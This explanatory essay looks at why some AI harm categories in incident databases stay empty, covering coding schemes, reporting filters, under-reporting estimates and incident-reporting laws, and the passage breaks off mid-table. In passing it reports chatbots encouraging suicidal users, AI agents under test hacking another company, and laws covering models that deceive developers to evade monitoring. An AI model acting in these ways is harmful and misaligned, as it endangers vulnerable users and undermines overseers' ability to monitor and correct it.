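# Detecting AI harm types that have no recorded incidents

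## Incident records and the difference between no reports, few reports and unclear reports

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which, according to news stories, court filings and other published sources, an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Researchers and policymakers use these databases to learn what goes wrong and keep it from happening again, much as aviation regulators use accident files. To count incidents, they sort the records into harm categories such as financial loss, physical injury or environmental damage. Some categories fill quickly, while others stay empty for years or hold only one or two cases.

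A category with no recorded incidents may mean that the harm has not occurred. It may also mean that nobody was in a position to notice the harm, that nobody reported it, or that the person or program sorting the cases put it in another category. Some harms have no category at all. Telling these situations apart first requires knowing what a record is and how records are counted.

### Three databases

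The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what goes in. In September 2026 its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incident numbers up to 1697. The actual number of incidents is slightly lower because editors retire duplicates. The database has still grown since June 2023, when it held a little over 540 incidents, according to *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

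The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news coverage. Software writes a summary of each event and a short argument for calling it an incident or a hazard. The third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), also takes submissions from the public. Researchers pooled 9,705 entries from all three. At most about 1,700 of those can have come from the AIID, so the other two probably supplied around 8,000. The same event can appear in more than one database, so the total is not a count of separate harms.

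The number of incidents added in a given month also doesn't track how much harm AI is doing that month. The AIID gained 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, but Atherton (2026), one of its editors, warned that some came from working through old reporting. The additions included a cluster of stories from Kosovo, which may simply reflect an editor's search for incidents there.

### From a news story to a number

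On 14 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC published a story about a patient whose urologist used an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and writes the notes. The program added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms, and the error devastated her. Five weeks later the story was on the front page of the AI Incident Database as Incident 1695.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how a news article enters the database. Somebody first enters the article as a report, which the database treats only as a piece of evidence. An editor then checks whether it describes a specific event, whether it identifies an AI system, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without that system. The harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source must support the essential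 facts. The editor then looks for an existing record of the same event and, if there is one, adds the article to it. Otherwise, the editor opens a new incident number, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system.

The incident does not count towards any type of harm until it is classified under a taxonomy, a fixed set of named and defined categories. The AIID hosts three, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*: one from CSET, one about technical causes of failure, and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate website, adds a scale for the severity of each type of harm. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the tracker at the time used a large language model to read all the reports on an incident, summarise them, list the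 harms and assign risk categories. In a second call, the model received only the structured list of harms, without the commentary from the original articles, and scored the severity of each type. Charts on the website show the number of incidents at each severity level, counting an incident with several kinds of harm several times.

In April 2025 the severity scale had ten categories. Five covered bodily injury, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five covered toxic content, discrimination, violations of rights, threats to democracy and breaches of privacy. None of the ten clearly fits the distress of the patient in the scribe story. The tracker's makers have since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse, so the current scale, set out in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, has thirteen. Under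 the old list, the article about that patient could not have added to a count of psychological harm, because there was no such count.

### Incident, hazard and near miss

The databases also differ in what they include. Atherton and McGregor define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." that implicates an AI system. The OECD's definition requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). It therefore excludes near misses, whereas AIAAIC includes events that potentially cause harm.

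A near miss is an event in which harm almost happened and something outside the system stopped it. The AIID's editors give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the safeguard worked and there is usually nothing to record.

"Hazard" is a broader term than "incident". The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) starts from the distinction between actual and potential harm, and a glossary from Globaia, which appears to follow the OECD's terms, defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, including near misses. The AIID's nearest equivalent is an "issue", a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) planned to bring "issues"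 into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

Hoffmann and Frase give an example in which the same failure could receive any of these labels, depending on the outcome. A self-driving car fails to detect a red light because of the angle of the sun. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss. If the junction is deserted, it is only an issue.

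A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee interrupts just before the transfer is an incident in the AIID and, on Globaia's reading, a hazard for the OECD. A harm category can therefore look empty in one collection while another holds several near misses. Legal definitions also differ. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires realised harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some cases in which a frontier model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, before anybody is hurt. The wide definition is more useful for finding missing harm types because a near miss shows that a harm is possible.

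### Four states of evidence

An empty category has a name and a definition, but no incident in a given database belongs to it on a given date. A zero covers only the records that somebody has sorted. CSET applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so a zero in a CSET category doesn't account for the many hundreds of incidents since. A category can also be empty because of how harm is defined. In the AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*, the manufacturing sector has three incidents when the chart covers everything CSET annotated, but no count when it covers only incidents that meet CSET's definition of AI harm.

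Sparse evidence means a few clear records, too few to estimate a rate or a trend. The same charts count incidents by the grounds on which AI systems treated people differently, with 43 for race and one for familial status or pregnancy. That one record, if it is sound, proves that the harm occurs, but it is not enough to determine whether such discrimination is forty times rarer than racial discrimination or just attracts less attention.

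Evidence is ambiguous when records exist but competent reviewers disagree about which category they belong to or whether they show harm at all. In October 2020, a Scottish football club's AI-powered camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the game. Hoffmann and Frase write that some people would see this as an inconvenience and others as emotional distress. Similar disagreement arises over serious incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Although they had the same instructions and reports, their agreement on severity was 0.31, usually labelled "fair", on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents is a very small sample, and the score mixes disagreement about how bad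 a harm was with disagreement about whether there was one.

An unnamed harm is one that has no category in the taxonomy being used, though it may be common in the records. Before the MIT tracker had a category for psychological harm, the AIID already contained incidents involving distress, but any count of them had to come from a source other than the tracker. CSET's framework has an "Other" category for this reason, which at least lets reviewers find such cases later. Without one, people classifying incidents have to put the case in a neighbouring category or leave it out.

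Different information moves a harm from one state to another:

| Present state | New information | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | One clear record that fits the definition | Sparse |
| Empty | A record whose cause or harm reviewers dispute | Ambiguous |
| Sparse | Many more clear records, and figures on how often people use the system | Enough to estimate a rate |
| Ambiguous | Facts about the cause, or a firmer rule for deciding | Sparse, or empty again |
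| Unnamed | A new definition and a second pass through the old records | Empty, sparse or ambiguous |

More reports fix sparse evidence but often do little to resolve ambiguity. If two reviewers cannot agree whether a camera's mistake is a harm, they are likely to disagree about fifty more like it. A category can also have both few clear reports and many unclear ones, such as one clear case and many disputed ones. Anyone reporting on such a category should give both numbers.

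### Harms that cannot happen yet

Some categories are empty because the harm cannot occur yet, so its exposure is zero. Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred, counted in units such as uses, users, decisions or miles driven. The expected number of records is roughly the exposure times the chance of harm on each occasion times the chance that an occurrence ends up in the database. If any of the three is zero, so is the count. When a harm could already occur but nobody has seen it, exposure is above zero, and the category is empty because of a low chance of harm, a low chance of a record, or luck.

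AI agents show how the first kind turns into the second. An agent here is a system that uses tools and permissions to carry out several steps on its own, such as deleting files, changing an account or starting a payment. Before organisations gave language models that authority, no model could delete a company's files by misusing it. A count of zero for that harm was accurate but gave no information about how safe such agents would be. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) described a "pronounced cluster" of agentic incidents. This does not by itself show that agents had become more dangerous per task, since greater use could also explain the rise in incidents.

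To tell the two cases apart, somebody needs to know whether any organisation uses a system in the relevant way, and since when. That information usually has to come from outside the incident records. CSET's discussion of "snow-blindness" in vehicles is a small example of how to do this. Bad weather degrades what a car's sensors pick up, which could make it miss lanes or obstacles. When Hoffmann and Frase wrote in 2023, fully self-driving cars were still mostly in testing, which kept exposure low. But semi-autonomous cars were already on the road in all kinds of weather, so the two researchers classed the problem as a present issue rather than speculation about future vehicles.

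Exposure can also start before anyone notices. CSET's annotators had a field for whether an AI system was interacting with another AI system, with a note that this "happens very rarely but is possible". That may have been accurate when it was written, but it needs checking again now that agents are widely used. An old count of zero in such a field should be listed with the date it was made.

### Environmental damage as a test

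*Harm Severity*, an older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker, reported that only one incident had scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. The tracker's current chart page lets users filter incidents by type and severity of harm, but its written findings do not mention environmental damage and so give no updated figure. The older count is therefore a poor guide to the present database.

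The AI Incident Database (AIID) now has at least two records that look like environmental damage, both involving Elon Musk's company xAI. Incident 1144 covers the gas turbines that xAI ran to power its Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee. It has nine reports, and its automatic classification under MIT's risk taxonomy is "6.6. Environmental harm". Incident 1677 concerns turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and lists air pollution and noise as the harms. The risk taxonomy is separate from the severity scale, so it doesn't show whether either incident would score above "negligible".

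The number may be low because the harm is rare. If the category means damage that an AI system does through its own outputs or actions, such as a faulty controller releasing waste into a river, there may be very few cases. Confirming this would take more than incident records, because it also requires figures on how many AI systems control pumps, furnaces or spraying equipment, and for how long.

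Another explanation is that much of the harm is diffuse. The MIT scale rates single incidents, and its makers state that it misses harms that build up across many events, such as labour displacement. Emissions and water use spread over hundreds of data centres build up in the same way. Under the AIID's rules, Atherton and McGregor exclude by default aggregate claims that nobody can break down into identifiable events, and they file studies of a general pattern as issues. Paeth and colleagues count harms of this kind among the hardest to index, because the effect on any one person may be unobservable. For this part of environmental damage, counting incidents would give a near-zero total whether the harm was small or enormous.

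That leaves attribution, and here the evidence is much more direct. In August 2024 the software behind the OECD's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Environmental Backlash Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2024) called the pollution a clear case of indirect environmental harm from AI, and therefore an incident. The monitor's entry from the following April, OECD's *Elon Musk’s xAI Facility Criticized for Polluting Memphis* (2025), contains two opposite arguments about the same smog. For one article, the software reasoned that the AI system's demand for power contributed to the pollution. For another, it reasoned that the harm came from the physical infrastructure and not from the AI system's outputs or behaviour. (These are machine-written arguments, and the OECD asks readers not to treat them as its official view.)

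Both arguments are reasonable, and they follow from different definitions. The phrase "directly or indirectly" covers the turbines. CSET's test would probably exclude them, since it requires a link to the AI's functionality itself and rejects cases where the AI is merely part of a system that did harm. Hoffmann and Frase apply that test to a driverless metro train that crashed into a wall in Delhi. They conclude that the crash was not an AI harm, even though the train ran on AI, because staff had failed to deploy the brakes after maintenance. The word "direct" in the older MIT finding also favors excluding the turbines. Atherton and McGregor use a but-for test and warn editors against accepting stories where AI is only adjacent, yet the AIID accepted both turbine cases.

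Attribution is the best-supported explanation for at least part of the low count, and much of the subject would never appear in the count because the harm is diffuse. Rarity is untested as an explanation. The right label for the category as a whole is "ambiguous". A written rule on whether an AI system's power supply counts as part of the system would change that, but more stories about turbines would not.

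The turbines also show how unreliable a raw count can be once a harm is on record. The OECD monitor returned to them in January 2026, after a ruling by the US environmental regulator, with *EPA Rules xAI Illegally Powered AI Data Centers, Causing Pollution in Memphis* (2026). It did so again in July with *SpaceXAI Data Centers Cause Environmental Harm Through Unpermitted Gas Turbines* (2026), by which time the total across the sites near Memphis and Southaven had reached 69 unpermitted turbines. There are now at least four entries in one database and two in another for what a Memphis resident might reasonably call one problem.

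### How coding erases the differences

Even when reports are clear about what they do and do not contain, the coding scheme can discard that information. The MIT severity scale has five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. An article about a deepfake scam that never mentions pollution, an inspection report that measured the air around a data centre and found nothing wrong, and a report of a real but trivial spill would all be coded as "negligible" for environmental damage.

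The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents. Rating each one for thirteen types of harm gives 20,800 ratings, most of which presumably concern harms the source article didn't mention. The tracker's confidence rating for each incident helps a little, but an article can describe a fraud in detail without mentioning the environment. The method Mylius described identifies the reported harms before scoring them, so the pipeline may well record the distinction between reported and unmentioned harms at an intermediate stage and lose it in the published scale.

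The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which deals with the technical side of incidents, handles uncertainty better. Its annotators mark a label "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does, and they attach the passage of text that supports the choice. The AI Incident Database's GMF page lists distributional bias as a known failure in 39 incidents and a potential one in 25. With a single yes-or-no label, the count would have been somewhere between 39 and 64, and readers couldn't have told how many of those cases were uncertain. But GMF applies these grades to goals, technologies and causes of failure, not to types of harm. "Potential" also still means that the annotator thinks the label probably fits, so neither grade covers a report that gives no information either way.

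CSET's schemes come closest to distinguishing the states, though not in every field. In the first edition, summarised on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, annotators rated the overall severity of 46 incidents as "negligible", meaning a minor inconvenience that was easy to remedy, and marked another 16 "unclear/unknown". Putting those 16 under "negligible" would have raised its count to 62. When annotators recorded whether harm had occurred or nearly occurred, "unclear/unknown" was the most common answer, with 44 incidents, against 41 for harm and 15 for near misses. In the field for deaths, however, "false" means only that there is no evidence that anyone died. This convention is sensible for plane crashes but risky for chatbots, because a user may die months later in another city without anyone linking the death to the chatbot.

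Annotators using the second edition can answer many questions with "yes", "no" or "maybe". Under the rules in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, they are to explain in writing whenever they leave the level of harm blank or mark it "unclear". They are to mark discrimination "yes" only on clear evidence and "unsure" when accounts conflict. The published charts also separate "none" from "unclear", but the chart for differential treatment shows only two incidents under "none" and no number under "unclear". Presumably the annotators left the field blank for most incidents without discrimination. If so, a blank means "does not apply", and counting only the "none" entries would understate the number of incidents without discrimination.

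For intangible harms such as violations of rights, CSET's second edition also deliberately drops the distinction between harm that happened and harm that might have happened, because reports in the AIID often lack the detail to tell them apart. A record in one of these categories therefore does not by itself show that the harm has ever occurred.

A scheme that kept every distinction would need five values for each type of harm: the source describes it, the source gives evidence against it, the source does not mention it, the source is unclear or the reviewers disagree, and nobody has checked. Only the second value records evidence that the harm did not occur. Such evidence is rare in news reports because journalists seldom write about harms that an event did not cause.

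## How harms drop out before they reach a database

A coding scheme can obscure only the harms that somebody has written up, and many never are. The inclusion probability, the chance that an occurrence of a harm ends up in the database, is the product of several probabilities, so a low value for any one of them can keep a category empty.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters that a case must pass through to become a record in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

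Detection means that somebody can notice the harm. Suppose a hiring program marks down applicants who took time off to care for a relative. Each applicant sees one rejection, and only a person comparing thousands of applications could see the pattern. Automated monitoring also misses a lot, even when the fault is in the developer's own service. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services where humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of them. That analysis could only include incidents that had been detected.

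People may also notice a harm without realising that an AI system caused it, which is a failure of attribution. If an AI scribe writes the wrong dose into a patient's notes and the patient falls ill, the hospital may record the case as a doctor's error.

The third filter, recording, stops a case when nobody creates a record or the record doesn't survive. An AI agent might delete a small firm's customer list, and the software might overwrite its activity log a week later. The owner would know something had gone wrong but couldn't show what. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools for investigators. Public databases rely on voluntary contributions, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning.

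Even a well-documented harm won't reach a database if the people who know about it keep quiet or tell someone who doesn't pass it on. The firm that lost its customer list might complain to the software vendor, accept a refund and tell no one else. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a European Commission poll in which consumers reported faulty products to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% of the time and to a government agency only 10% of the time. Employees may also keep quiet because they fear reprisals, and Wei and Heim note that this fear persists even where reporting is anonymous.

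A harm is captured when a database picks up a report that is already public. If a Tanzanian newspaper reports in Swahili that a face recognition system has locked pensioners out of their payments, contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) may never read the story. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AIID, 84% of which came from 123 named people. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some use keyword alerts or translation software. The OECD's monitor takes its articles from a news platform, so it depends less on what individuals read, but it can't include events that the platform misses.

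Finally, the report has to fit the database's scope. If a study found that pupils across a school district wrote worse after two years with an AI tutor, the AIID's editors would probably file it as an "issue" because it describes a general pattern, and the incident count would stay the same.

Cases don't always go through the filters in this order, but the order doesn't change the arithmetic. For example, a coroner may record a death months before a relative finds the chatbot conversations that preceded it, so attribution comes after recording.

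### How the losses multiply

If half of the cases that reach each filter get through it, about 1.6% (0.5⁶) remain after six filters. Out of 10,000 occurrences, about 156 would become records, even though no single filter seems especially strict.

A second hypothetical harm passes each of five of the filters 90% of the time, but people almost never recognise AI as its cause, so only one case in 10,000 passes attribution. All the numbers here are invented.

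| | First harm | Second harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing attribution | 50% | 0.01% |
| Chance of passing each of the other five filters | 50% | 90% |
| Inclusion probability | 1.6% | 0.006% |
| Expected records from 10,000 occurrences | 156 | 0.6 |
| Expected records from 100,000 occurrences | 1,563 | 6 |

After 10,000 people have suffered the harm, the second category will quite likely still be empty, because its expected count is only 0.6 records. Even after 100,000, it would hold about six records, and the harm would look rare. Recruiting more contributors or translating more newspapers would hardly help, because removing every loss at the other five filters would raise the expected count for 10,000 people only from 0.6 to 1. Anyone trying to fill an empty category therefore needs to know which filter removes the largest share of cases.

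Modest differences at each filter can also produce a large gap overall. A harm that passes each filter 70% of the time will appear about 160 times as often as an equally common harm that passes each filter 30% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues write that reporting biases "compound multiplicatively" across the stages. A gap this large is plausible because one trait can lower the odds at several filters. For example, a victim with little money is less likely to find out what happened, to sue, or to interest a journalist.

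### Which harms get through

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms most likely to be recorded are sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by an AI system. Recording is also more likely if the victim is an individual who speaks English, has resources and is willing to talk, and if a regulator oversees the sector. Their examples are a fatal autonomous vehicle crash, which a regulator investigates, and a shocking output from an American chatbot, which goes viral until the company puts out a statement.

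Cases in the middle have been detected and recorded but are held up at attribution or disclosure. They include bias claims that surface through lawsuits, problems that academic researchers find through surveys before the press does, and terrorism-related incidents that governments keep secret for national security reasons.

Slow, subtle and diffuse harms are the least likely to appear in a database, particularly if they affect marginalised or remote people. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model in a country where English is not the main language. The model penalises people in certain postcodes, but no borrower can afford to pursue a claim and no journalist covers it. Eventually the lender replaces the system, and nobody identifies the pattern. Mengesha and colleagues give no percentages for the three groups of harms they rank, so the ranking is their informed judgement.

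*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how this affects a set of records. The researchers collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed or could have harmed a minor. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC Repository and 47 from the AIID. Where the reports allowed it, the researchers gave each incident one code for the harm to the individual child. Sexualisation was the most common, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Compulsive use had 79 and self-harm 69.

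Jiao and colleagues warn against concluding that sexualisation outweighs emotional dependency or gradual persuasion. Dependency builds in private over months and rarely produces a reportable event, whereas a fake nude image passed around a school produces victims, a date and often a police file. This explanation is plausible, but the study can't test it because its data include only harms that were reported. Some slow harms do get recorded. Compulsive use was the most common type of psychological harm in the collection, perhaps because lawsuits and regulators' actions can put private problems on the public record.

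One of their worked examples shows how a slow harm can get into a database and still go uncounted. A fourteen-year-old boy formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. His dependency on the chatbot became reportable when he died, but the researchers coded the harm to him as loss of life. They recorded the dependency only as a type of design failure, so the case adds nothing to a count of psychological harm.

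Their codebook also has harm types with no incidents, including desensitisation, stigmatisation, and anxiety or distress. The zero for anxiety probably doesn't mean that no children experienced it, because the codebook has a separate "emotional distress" type that does contain incidents, and a one-code rule excludes any harm that accompanies a more serious one. Desensitisation is slow and private, and a child who becomes used to violent content is unlikely to complain about it, so the detection filter alone could explain that zero.

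### The self-harm case study

Mengesha and colleagues also compared database records of one private harm with an estimate from other sources. For 2024 and again for 2025, they estimated the number of conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

The researchers first had a language model search the AIID. It found two matching incidents for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. Of those twelve, six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given such replies, and three were broad accounts covering many conversations. The search tool also estimates how many instances of harm each entry describes, and it put the 2025 total between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the broad accounts made up nearly all of that total. The OECD's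 monitor initially returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and broad accounts, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

No public source counts the conversations themselves, so the researchers built an estimate in three steps:

1. They estimated how many people in the US used a chatbot each week. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025, and roughly 18% of them were in the US. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms fell from about 75% to 60% over the period, and the researchers used it to scale up to all chatbots. The result rose from about 34 million US users a week to 243 million.
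2. They multiplied this by 0.15%. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about this share of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
3. They applied OpenAI's figures on how often its models gave an "undesired" response in such conversations. They read these as about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

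That gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024, of which about 31,000 got a bad response. The estimate for all of 2024 is roughly 4 million conversations and 2.4 million failures, and for 2025 it is 12 million and 4 million. The failure rate fell from 60% to a third, but the number of failures rose because use grew faster than the models improved.

This calculation depends on several assumptions, and some are weak. The 0.15% figure comes from one company in late 2025, and the researchers applied it to every chatbot in both years. Google had published no equivalent figure for Gemini by May 2026. Companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, may differ a great deal from ChatGPT. The calculation also assumes each user has one relevant conversation a week, though some people have several and a long one can continue into the next week.

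The failure rate may be the weakest part of the estimate. OpenAI measured it on "challenging self harm and suicide conversations". Models probably fail more often on these than on typical conversations, so 60% is probably too high for conversations overall. OpenAI also gave no figures for models older than GPT-4o, so the rate for early 2024 is an extrapolation. The researchers assumed their harm estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, which would put the 2024 figure between 1.2 million and 4.8 million. They could also have given no number, which their method requires when the plausible range is too wide.

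Dividing the 2.4 million conversations by the AIID's two incidents does not give an under-reporting rate, because they are different kinds of event. The two incidents are deaths, but most of the 2.4 million conversations with an inadequate reply presumably did not end in physical injury. Calculating the rate would require the number of suicides in 2024 to which a chatbot contributed, which nobody knows.

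The 2025 figures show that the ratio is a poor measure of coverage. Dividing 4 million failures by the 10,014 to 110,025 instances in the AIID suggests that the database recorded between one in 400 and one in 36. The ratio improved several thousandfold in a year because the AIID happened to add two entries that each described a great many conversations, not because coverage improved that much.

An inadequate reply to a suicidal person almost never becomes a record unless physical harm follows. The comparison does at least show that a researcher relying on the databases alone could not have known whether such replies numbered in the hundreds or the millions. Only the company's own data indicated the scale. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend surveys and figures from providers for harms that are too private or diffuse to report.

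They also argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same in both years cancels out. This helps little with an empty category, since a count of zero in both years shows no trend.

### Measured under-reporting in drug safety

Medical researchers have measured under-reporting rates because they can count the same events in two ways. Doctors and others report suspected side effects to a national or regional system. Separately, a research team closely examines a group of patients, finds as many side effects as it can, and checks how many of them were reported to the system.

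*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, so the typical system received about one reaction in seventeen. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%.

Most serious reactions also go unreported, and severity apparently improves reporting only a little. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In five hospital studies, the rate for serious reactions was still 95%. In nineteen studies of specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction, the median was 85%.

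These rates probably understate the total loss. The research teams could only count reactions that they had detected and linked to a drug, so cases that go undetected or are never linked to a drug are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The studies mostly measure whether people report the reactions a careful observer would have found. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

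Applying the 94% from drug reporting to AI incidents would be a mistake, because drug reporting has official forms, trained reporters and an agency whose job is to read the reports, and most users of AI systems have none of these. This suggests that AI harms go unreported more often, although a dramatic chatbot failure can attract more press than a mild drug reaction such as a rash. The rate also varies within medicine. For the same number of cases, a system that misses 82% receives nine times as many reports as one that misses 98%, so even there no single correction factor would turn reports into a true count.

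Reporting systems can capture most incidents in the right conditions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Those reports come in through more than ten systems, and a bird strike is a sudden event that trained staff are likely to notice and unlikely to blame on anything else. AI harms that are slow and private have none of these advantages.

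### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reporting can widen the disclosure filter, but only for events above the legal threshold. The three best-known laws set it high:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies responsible for "high-risk" AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
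| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | The same list as California | 72 hours in most cases | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

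The Digital Omnibus, which amended the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73, the duty to report serious incidents, is outside those sections, so its own date may not have moved. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably has little effect until the rules on those systems apply. Providers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

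In California, the requirement of death or injury excludes many incidents. *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* (San Francisco Public Press) reported that lawmakers considered a broader duty to report hacking but narrowed it to cases with physical harm. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI hacked another company, and a state official told a hearing that this "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The chair of the responsible state assembly committee said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

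An earlier version of New York's law tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final text uses California's definition, so it covers the same events, but with a shorter reporting deadline. It also provides for a channel for the public to report incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. That could bring in cases that developers miss or don't disclose, as long as they are serious enough to qualify. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting.

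These reporting rules would do little about the harms that databases already miss. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot doesn't clearly fit any item on the California and New York list. In the EU a death counts as a serious incident, but a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so any report would probably have to come under the separate duty for the largest models. Inadequate replies that lead to no injury fall below all three thresholds, even if there are millions of them.

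In principle, a reporting duty is more likely to cover the credit-scoring model. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the EU classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Penalising certain postcodes could breach obligations that protect fundamental rights. But someone at the company would first have to discover the pattern, and a duty to report it doesn't make anyone look for it.

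Companies can avoid reporting an incident when the threshold is vague or has an exception. Wei and Heim describe American state laws that required firms to report data breaches unless the data was encrypted. Some firms did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. In September 2026, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommended extending the AI laws to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommended rules on what data developers must keep, which would address the recording filter.

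Reports to a regulator also don't have to be made public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU has no mandate to combine or publish the reports it receives, and that the California and New York laws do not require public disclosure. A harm category can therefore stay empty in the AIID even when a government office has a case on file.

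## What a count of zero proves

When people conclude from an empty category that AI is not causing a harm, they often rely on two doubtful premises: that we would have heard about the harm if AI were causing it, and that we have not heard about it. The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are.

The premise "We have not heard about it" depends on where somebody looked. A researcher who relied on the early MIT tracker, for example, would not have heard of any psychological harm. The other premise is harder to check because it concerns what would have happened if the harm were real.

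### "I would have heard about it by now"

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), describes the "no news shortcut", which is assuming that something hasn't happened because we haven't heard that it has. It often works, so anyone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume it is still standing. But a friend of Goldberg's used it to deny that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades, and he was wrong because the news had barely covered the fall. The shortcut assumes that the facts are easy to observe, that competent reporters would manage to publish them, and that their reports would reach us. All of this would be true if the Eiffel Tower collapsed. The shortcut is unreliable for a hiring program that marks down people who cared for a relative, because that harm is hard to observe.

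Goldberg's academic work splits these assumptions into five conditions, which Bayruns García sets out in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*. Each can fail for an incident database:

| Condition | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Somebody is disposed to report on the subject | No journalist or contributor follows the use of AI in prisons |
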